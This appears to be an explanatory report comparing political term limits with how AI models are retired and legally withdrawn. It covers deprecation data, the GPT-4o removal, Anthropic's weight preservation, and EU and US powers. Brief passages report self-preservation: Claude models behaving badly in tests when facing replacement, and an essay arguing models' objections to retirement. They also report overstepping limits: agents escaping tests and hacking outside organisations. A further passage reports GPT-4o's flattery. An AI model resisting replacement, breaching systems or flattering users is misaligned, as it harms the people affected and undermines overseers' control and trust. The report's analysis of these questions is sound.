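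Term limits can benefit even authoritarian governments. Versteeg and colleagues cite research suggesting that ambitious politicians are less likely to plot a coup if they know the top job will become vacant. Mexico had eleven presidents between 1938 and 2000, all from the same party. Each was limited to a single term, which prevented any one man from ruling for life but did not stop the party from holding power for seventy years.

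The least fair aspect of a two-term limit is that it tends to remove people who did well. It affects only those whom voters have already re-elected, while elections remove many of the others.

### How presidents escape

People often have some control over the limits that constrain them. New York City's voters limited their mayor to two terms in 1993 and refused to allow a third in 1996. In 2008, as Michael Bloomberg's second term was ending, the city council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third term, which also helped its own members. Two years later, voters restored the two-term limit by three to one, but officials already in office could still serve a third term.

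Some presidents try to get around their term limits. Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 occasions between 2000 and 2018, in 106 countries, when a president was due to reach a term limit. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, 40 of them successful. They report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made an attempt, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. That is higher than 60 out of 234, or 26 per cent, perhaps because some presidents had left office before the date arrived.

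No president in the study simply ignored the constitution. Their main methods were as follows.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

The last column doesn't show which method works best, because a president who can get a whole new constitution is probably strong enough to succeed in other ways. Rates based on only a few cases also mean little on their own. One more attempt at delaying elections, if it failed, would lower that method's success rate from 100 to 75 per cent.

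Courts rarely helped enforce the limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, after he had amended the constitution to get a second. Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that succeeded. Niger's court tried and failed, and in 30 per cent of the successful evasions the courts helped the president. When attempts to amend the constitution failed, it was usually because the public resisted. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament building. In Zambia, after a long and sometimes violent campaign, Frederick Chiluba dropped his bill the day before it was due in parliament because he expected to lose.

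Presidents overstayed their term limits in only about one case in six, and most never tried to. Nobody can tell how many of those who left would have done so without a limit, but limits probably deter some presidents from trying to stay, because they give the opposition a fixed date and a clear breach to protest.

There have been more attempts since the study. In El Salvador, judges appointed by President Nayib Bukele's allies allowed him to seek a second consecutive term, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit. The United States constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) describes a renewed debate about loopholes in that rule after Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term and his company sold "Trump 2028" merchandise.

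Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, think the American rule may be a poor model because it is permanent. In their view, a would-be authoritarian is more likely to leave if he can hope to come back, and his absence gives other politicians time to build support. Rome's ten-year interval worked on the same principle. But an interval helps only if the president really gives up power. When Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, he became prime minister under his ally Dmitry Medvedev. He returned as president in 2012, and in 2020 he had the constitution amended so that his earlier terms no longer counted.

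## How are AI models retired today, and what does retirement cost?

AI companies set the retirement dates for their own models and can usually change them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish the dates on which particular models will stop answering requests, and they usually recommend a newer model to replace each one.

OpenAI's minimum notice is six months for most models and three months for specialised variants and image generators, but it may be only two weeks for preview models, which OpenAI releases for early testing. Anthropic names a date before which it does not expect to retire a model, usually a year after release. Google's *Gemini deprecations* similarly lists an "earliest" shutdown date for its stable models, about a year after release.

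Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used such lists to calculate how long 141 dated versions of text models lasted. Some were still in service, and leaving them out would have made lifespans look too short, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which is common in medical studies where some patients outlive the study. For each month after release, the method calculates what share of the models that had reached that age survived the month, then multiplies the monthly shares together. The median lifespan was 16 months. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report almost the same median, 16.45 months, from 22 retirements at three companies.

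| Company | Minimum notice | Date given in advance | Median time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, depending on the type of model | None until it announces the retirement | 18 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | "Not sooner than" a date about a year after release | 16 months |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | "Earliest" shutdown about a year after release, for stable models | 10 months |

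Google's median is shorter than the year it gives its stable models, presumably because the count includes previews.

The companies do not always keep to their schedules. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API, although both seem to fall under its six-month rule. Google set 31 March 2026 as the firm date for ending Gemini 2.0 Flash, then postponed the shutdown to 1 June. The date can also depend on where a customer uses the model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, but plans to keep it in the API until April 2027.

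### Is retirement a term limit?

Microsoft's cloud service comes closest to a term limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, it schedules each generally available model version for retirement 18 months after launch, with some exceptions. Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates set a minimum period of service but no maximum.

The reasons for retirement are different too. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists better reliability, an easier choice for developers and "declining usage" as the reasons for a group of retirements announced in September 2025. None of these reasons is a concern about a model having too much power.

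Most of the decline in usage comes from competition. Zhang and colleagues tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of code. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year. By the time the company that made it announced a retirement date, typically eleven months after release, a model had 2.5 per cent of its peak share.

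They explain the speed by noting that a model's capability stays the same after release while its rivals improve. The model therefore loses share exponentially, at a rate equal to buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the rivals' rate of improvement. They estimate the sensitivity at 2.74 and the improvement at 1.03 units a year, where one unit is a standard deviation in capability across the models on sale. After a small correction for the model's own share, the product is 2.78, so after a year the model keeps e^−2.78 of its share, or about 6 per cent. The losses they measured directly imply about 8 per cent.

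Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. The split depends on the assumption that the appeal of models more than six months old stayed constant. When the researchers assumed this only for models more than a year old, the rivals' portion of the loss fell to about half. Either way, a company that wanted to keep its models in service longer could do little to keep them competitive.

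Unlike a two-term limit, which removes a governor who has won re-election, a retirement schedule removes a model that most buyers have already left. The successor is usually more capable, so retirement does not reduce the power of the models in service. The developer also keeps its position, much as Mexico's ruling party did while its presidents changed. A schedule offers little protection against a dangerous new model, which could be in service for a year or more before its retirement date.

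On these figures, withdrawing a model also seems to cost less as it ages, although OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to switch. But the market was growing so fast that the median leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less in dollars than it had soon after launch. The rate of decline also varied by use. A leading model lost half its share of programming work in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation did not decline.

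### Broken software

Software that relies on a retired model stops working unless somebody updates it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) that moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Of 22,555 commits, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and agreed that 62 per cent were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the results for false matches.

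An estimated 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown date. In the checked sample, 40 per cent of these late migrations were repairs to software in use, while 45 per cent were planned changes that mentioned no failure. These figures suggest that about a third of all migrations were late repairs. Only 55 per cent of late repairs arrived within three months of the shutdown.

Longer notice seems to help. About 89 per cent of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66 per cent for OpenAI's, and Kim's regression implies that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60 per cent. The clearest success was OpenAI's Assistants API, where customers had a year's notice and only 13 per cent were late. But because this was a whole programming interface, replacing it meant rewriting code, which may have made customers plan ahead. Among the other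 retirements, about two months' notice left between 79 and 97 per cent of migrations late, and about six months' notice left between 59 and 97 per cent late. A few extra months may therefore achieve less than the regression suggests.

A shutdown date may have little effect if people expect it to be postponed. When Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash, developers kept migrating at a nearly constant rate, with no rush before the shutdown and no surge in repairs after it. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns with firm dates, developers made 25 times the usual number of fixes. Kim could not tell whether Google's shutdown was really more gradual or whether fewer of the programs depended on the model.

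Most repairs were small. A program that only sent text to a model typically needed six new lines of code. Programs that used a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own data, needed a median of 693 lines because that extra training is lost when the underlying model is retired. In about 8 per cent of genuine migrations, the program had hidden the error, which made the failure hard to notice. One program that identified dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

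Kim could see only public code whose authors mentioned the retired model. Large companies with private code may plan better, and people who abandoned their projects after a shutdown would not appear in the data.

Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that in December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for some older Gemini models, which may keep existing software working. If the routing sends requests to a newer model, it will prevent an outage, but customers may be relying on a model they have never tested.

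### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation.

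The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned to service. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. A user who selected GPT-4o could therefore still get some answers from another model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, only 15 days later. Its published notice periods cover the API, so they did not help ChatGPT subscribers. On 13 February it also retired the main versions of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o six months earlier. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April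 in versions of ChatGPT they had customised, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The last versions in the API are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag that 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count towards two reasons.

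| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Attachment to the model was the most common reason, and only 2.3 per cent of the classified posts were mainly about finding an alternative. But many posts objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. This objection would be stronger if a model were withdrawn without proof, because users would lose it on short notice and might never learn whether it had been dangerous.

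The study cannot show how common these feelings were. Most people who used the hashtag had joined a campaign to keep the model, and the average account posted nearly ten times. Most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users never took part. The campaign was still large, and a reversal followed in August, though not in February.

Some people thought the campaign was a reason to retire the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's view that GPT-4o was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. The concern about flattery had some basis, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too agreeable. But treating users' loyalty as evidence of harm leaves them no way to defend a model they like. Aristotle's account of ostracism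 raises a similar difficulty, because he listed having many friends among the reasons for removing a man.

### Research that nobody can repeat

Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts, and OpenAI also plans to shut down that model in the API on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers probably won't be able to check the results by rerunning the model. They could still test the categories by having people read a sample of the posts, but that wouldn't show whether GPT-4o mini would sort the posts the same way twice.

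The problem is more serious when a model has helped make a decision about a person. Suppose a lender used a model to reject an applicant, who later claims the model would have accepted the same application from someone else. A record of the decision shows the model's output, but testing the claim requires running the model on an altered version of the application. Ku and Siddiqui point out that EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but does not require them to keep the model available.

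A replacement model may decide the same cases differently. Ku and Siddiqui examined the results of an experiment in which several models approved or declined the same 50 cases. Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, had recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-OSS decided 19 of the 50 cases differently from Llama, declining 18 that Llama had approved. The approval rate fell from 46 to 12 per cent.

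Random variation explains little of this. When the experimenters ran each case three times on the same model, the decision changed in only about 2 per cent of cases. But the two models had different limits on answer length, and only the replacement had a setting for how much to reason, so some of the difference may come from the settings. Ku and Siddiqui also chose the comparison after the experiment was over. With 50 cases, the true rate of reversal could be between about 26 and 52 per cent, and even the lower figure would matter to people whose applications had been approved.

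Both models are open-weight, so an auditor could download them and run them elsewhere. For a closed model, the auditor would need the developer's help.

A study can become impossible to repeat even while the model's name remains in service. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. They examined nine companies and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its safety evaluation. Keeping an old model available would help researchers only if they could also be sure it was unchanged.

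### Preserving weights and interviewing models

In November 2025 Anthropic announced measures to reduce the harm from retiring its models. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model and of future models in significant use inside the company. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, and keep the transcript with a report on its time in service. The company will also record any preferences the model expresses about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

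Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. The third reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The fourth is safety, because in tests some Claude models facing replacement behaved in ways the company did not want. Anthropic hopes to reduce this behaviour partly through training and partly by making retirement less threatening to models.

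The safety argument resembles Tridimas's explanation that an Athenian aristocrat might accept the risk of ostracism because a mild penalty gives people less reason to fight. It is uncertain whether this works for AI models, because the tests used fictional situations and a model might behave differently during a real retirement. But keeping the weights costs little compared with training a new model, so promising to keep them could be worthwhile even if the safety benefit is small.

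Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement, but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic developed a standard process and published advice for users. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitments went beyond any he had seen from other AI companies, but that Anthropic still had to find a practical way to let people use older models.

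It has since done this for one model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company formally retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its Claude app and, on request, through the API. In its interview, the model had asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, whose essays staff review but do not edit. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for other models. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had retired seven more models from its API.

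Critics want Anthropic to go further. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that retirement is disrespectful to models that object to it and may make later models less trustworthy. The group found that newer Claude models objected less than older ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, but the result could also mean that Anthropic's training has worked. The models' answers about retirement cannot settle the question, because training shapes those answers.

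### What stays behind

Customers who lose one model usually move to another from the same developer. Kim found that only 8 per cent of migrations were to a different company, so customers generally still depend on the same developer after a retirement. Their staff may also keep following procedures they designed around the old model.

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains in an organisation after it stops using an AI system. It can include distorted records, routines that no longer make sense, and lasting disadvantages for people the system treated unfairly. Staff may have lost the skill to make decisions without the system, the public may no longer trust the organisation, and nobody may accept responsibility for the mistakes. Records are a particular danger because a risk score can stay in a person's file after the system that produced it is gone, and officials may later treat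 the score as fact.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of hiring decisions that mostly favoured men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. Recruiters who had seen the scores might have picked up some of the same bias, but Frimpong acknowledges that no published evidence shows they did.

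In the better-documented Dutch childcare benefits case, false accusations of fraud and the resulting debts led youth-protection services to remove children from their homes more than 1,600 times. The tax authority's program was one part of a harsh enforcement system, so an ordinary retirement would rarely leave this much damage.

An organisation that withdraws a model on suspicion may still have to decide which of the model's past decisions to review, and it may need to run the model to find out which ones were wrong. Preserved weights make this possible if the developer lets investigators run them. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights, but the promise does not give anyone outside the company the right to run them.

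## Who may legally pull an AI model without proof of harm?

Officials in the European Union and the United States can take an AI model away from its users before it has hurt anyone. Most of the EU's powers to do this require a finding that a company broke a rule, but not that anyone was harmed. American export officials can act on less than such a finding, and they can keep their reasons private. Developers can withdraw their own models whenever they like, and the largest have published rules for when they would hold one back.

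### European powers

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as versions of GPT, from AI systems built on them, such as ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most of the systems.

| Power | Who holds it | What officials must find | Notice and hearing | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
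| Article 93 (models) | The Commission | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least 10 working days to respond | No set limit |
| Interim measures (models) | The Commission | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | The hearing can come afterwards | No set limit |
| Article 79 (systems) | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | A breach of the Act | Up to 15 working days to put things right | Provisional at first, then indefinite if nobody objects |
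| Article 82 (high-risk systems) | The same authorities | A risk, even though the system complies with the Act | A deadline that the authority chooses | Until the system no longer presents the risk |

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider (the Act's word for a developer) restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the power to make such requests as the last of three escalating powers. The AI Office can first demand documents, then test the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and only then ask for changes.

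Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to matter across the EU. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so read literally, it lets the Commission take the harshest measure on less evidence than a milder one. Judges would probably reject that reading because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. Christoph assumes that the AI Office would first have to identify a breach or a serious systemic risk. On either reading, the Commission does not have to prove that the model has harmed anyone.

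The AI Office may talk to the provider before requesting anything. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product safety. Under that law, officials must state their reasons and hear the company before they act. If the matter is too urgent for a prior hearing, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what they did. A company can also ask the EU's courts to annul a binding decision, though the decision normally stays in force during the case.

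In July 2026 the Commission gave itself a faster option through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which allows it to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first examination to have broken the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to suspending a model on suspicion. The rules set no date on which the suspension must end, although Athenian ostracism had a fixed term. EU competition law and the EU's law on online platforms also require interim orders to run for a specified period, after which officials have to renew them or let them lapse.

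Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, show the provider the documents mentioned in those findings. A provider could therefore get a fuller hearing over a fine than over an urgent ban that costs it much more.

### Systems that break the rules, and systems that do not

*Article 79* works in stages. Suppose Spain's authority suspects a program for screening job applicants of discriminating against women. If it has sufficient reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the program complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it gives the company a deadline to fix, withdraw or recall the program. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or recall the program in Spain, and it must notify the Commission and other member states.

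The ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the program does something the Act prohibits outright. The other countries' authorities must then restrict the program too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides the dispute under Article 81, and Spain must lift the ban if the Commission finds it unjustified.

A suspected risk is enough to start this process, but the authority can ban a system only if it finds a breach. Article 82 fills this gap for high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. High-risk systems include programs for hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. The authority can require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The article does not mention withdrawal, but sometimes that would be the only measure that works.

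Article 82 is the European power closest to ostracism, because it lets officials act against a company that has done nothing wrong. But they must identify a particular risk, and the Commission must then consult the company and decide whether the measure was justified. The Athenians required neither a reason nor a review. Article 82 applies only to AI systems, so a national authority cannot use it to withdraw a general-purpose model from every product that contains it.

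### What changed in 2026, and what the Commission has done

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Article 93, but it moved control of many popular systems to the AI Office. When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office alone now enforces the Act against that system. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems that police forces provide. The office must notify a country's national authority before it bans or recalls a system there, and it must send the company preliminary findings before deciding that the company broke the rules.

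A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the Act can now only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. This spares developers from facing 27 regulators, but if the AI Office is slow or unwilling to act, no national authority can use the Act to step in.

The amendments also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, so an authority could not yet fault the Spanish hiring program for breaking them. Article 82 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 82*. It covers systems that comply with rules, most of which do not yet apply, so it is unclear how much authorities can do with it before the postponed rules apply.

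The Commission's powers over models took effect on the same day. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

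The Commission first spoke publicly of recalls after a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computers. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office later sent both companies formal requests because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

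Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to act on some of the strongest warning signs until the developer releases the model. Reading the Act more broadly would let regulators supervise laboratories, which the exemption seems meant to prevent.

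By early December 2026, nobody had reported a withdrawal or recall under Article 93. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use the article. Christoph points out that when the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened its first case within months but fined nobody in the first year. The AI Office also seems understaffed, and Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

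Privacy regulators have moved faster. In March 2023, before finishing its investigation, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy because it suspected several breaches of privacy law, including a failure to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority then listed the changes it wanted before the service could return. OpenAI made enough of them, and ChatGPT was back about four weeks after it was blocked.

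### American export controls

The strongest American power comes from a trade law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also privately inform a single company by letter that a particular activity now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials can send such a letter if they find that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. They have often sent these letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip there, and that officials had said the requirement would last indefinitely.

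Export law can affect users inside the United States because letting a foreign national there use controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country. A developer with millions of users may not know their nationalities, so an order that bars only foreigners can take a model away from everyone, as happened with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

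The government did not publish the order or name the law behind it. Just Security considers the 2018 act the most likely basis, because the Commerce Secretary reportedly issued the order. Officials had used private letters before, but none as broad as this one, which covered every foreign national in the world. If officials relied on their authority over weapons of mass destruction, it fit poorly, because the reported concern was that users could get past one model's safeguards and have it look for software vulnerabilities.

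A company that receives such a letter gets no hearing first. It normally has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a lawsuit would have to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The restriction lasts until the department lifts it or grants a licence.

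These features make sense for what the power was designed to do. If a shipment of chips is about to leave for a weapons laboratory, a hearing could delay the order until it is too late, and publishing the reason might reveal how officials found out. The features make less sense for a model that millions of people already use. Just Security mentions speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Officials could have answered this speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and the steps that would end the restriction. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted for safety or out of a grudge.

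Export controls are also of little use against open-weight models, because they generally do not cover technology that anyone can already download.

### A voluntary federal order and two state laws

Ten days earlier, on 2 June 2026, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test their most advanced models before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the final version allows 30 days for this review, down from a proposed 90. The National Security Agency runs the tests against classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report that agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

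The order gives nobody the power to stop a release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any intention to require a licence or approval. A developer may decline the review, or take part and ignore the result. But officials who find something alarming in a voluntary test could use export controls, so a developer may have reason to worry about what it volunteers.

California's and New York's AI safety laws also do not let officials pull a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes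 effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Legislators in both states had wanted stronger laws. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to include a way to shut their models down completely, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. The New York legislature's original bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition. The laws that both states enacted mostly require disclosure.

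A federal bill would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had taken part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Officials would no longer need a reason to suspect a particular model, because every advanced model would have to go through the same tests. The bill expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

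### Why American law distrusts naming a target

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. English parliaments had used such laws to execute or banish their enemies, and several American states used them during the Revolution against people loyal to Britain. The ban rests on much the same principle as Constant's objection to ostracism. An American law that let voters banish a citizen by name would almost certainly violate the ban.

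A law can name its target and still be constitutional. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and applied to him alone. The Court reasoned that he was "a legitimate class of one" because only his papers urgently needed protection. The harder question is usually whether a law punishes its target. Courts consider whether the burden resembles a traditional punishment such as banishment or confiscation, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish.

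A government cannot escape the ban just by calling a measure preventive. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for a Communist to serve as a union official, which Congress had passed to prevent political strikes. The Court reasoned that imprisonment is still punishment when it is meant to prevent future harm, as it often is. Later courts have had to decide when a burden is proportionate enough to the danger that it no longer looks like punishment.

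Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, lost its case against the US government in 2018. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal agencies to remove its products, and Congress then banned them by name from all federal computers. Officials did not have to show that Kaspersky had helped Russia spy. They feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's deep access to the computers it protects, with or without the company's cooperation. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress was protecting federal networks. The court weighed the probability of an attack together with the damage it could do, which is how Bengio and colleagues define risk. The burden on Kaspersky was also limited, because it could still sell to everyone else. That changed in 2024, when the Commerce Department banned sales of the software throughout the country under a separate power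 over technology from foreign adversaries.

The law against TikTok imposed a much heavier burden. In April 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The same appeals court rejected the argument that this was a bill of attainder, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling. The Supreme Court considered only whether the law violated freedom of speech, and upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The justices accepted that China might use the app to collect data on some 170 million American users. They did not require proof that it had done so, because legislators must often act on reasonable predictions.

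TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a deal in January 2026 transferred the American business to a new joint venture. The preventive ban went unenforced for a year, even though it had survived every legal challenge and Congress had called the danger urgent.

No court has applied these cases to the withdrawal of an AI model, but they suggest that judges would be more likely to uphold a law that addressed a specific danger, let the developer continue its other business and specified how the developer could end the restriction. A law that named an American developer would be harder to defend, because both cases involved companies under the influence of a foreign adversary, and judges usually defer to the government on that subject. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by writing a rule that covers every model with a given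 capability.

The ban on bills of attainder applies only to legislatures. Congress has to debate and vote in public before it can act against one company, and a court can then ask whether Congress meant to punish the company. A Commerce Department official can send a private letter to one company without facing that test, so the company would have to rely on other constitutional rights, such as due process.

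### Developers' own thresholds

Several developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards, or to delay a release, once a model reaches a set level of capability, even if it has caused no harm. This rarely amounts to removing a model for its power alone, because the developer can usually release it once the safeguards are ready.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. An internal group of safety experts makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. The framework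 lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

Anthropic originally made the firmest promise, committing in its 2023 policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not, arguing that if only the more careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. It now publishes a list of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. The argument has some force when competitors' models are just as dangerous, but every developer could use it to justify not pausing.

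Developers can also restrict a model instead of withholding it altogether. Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 but offered Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public.

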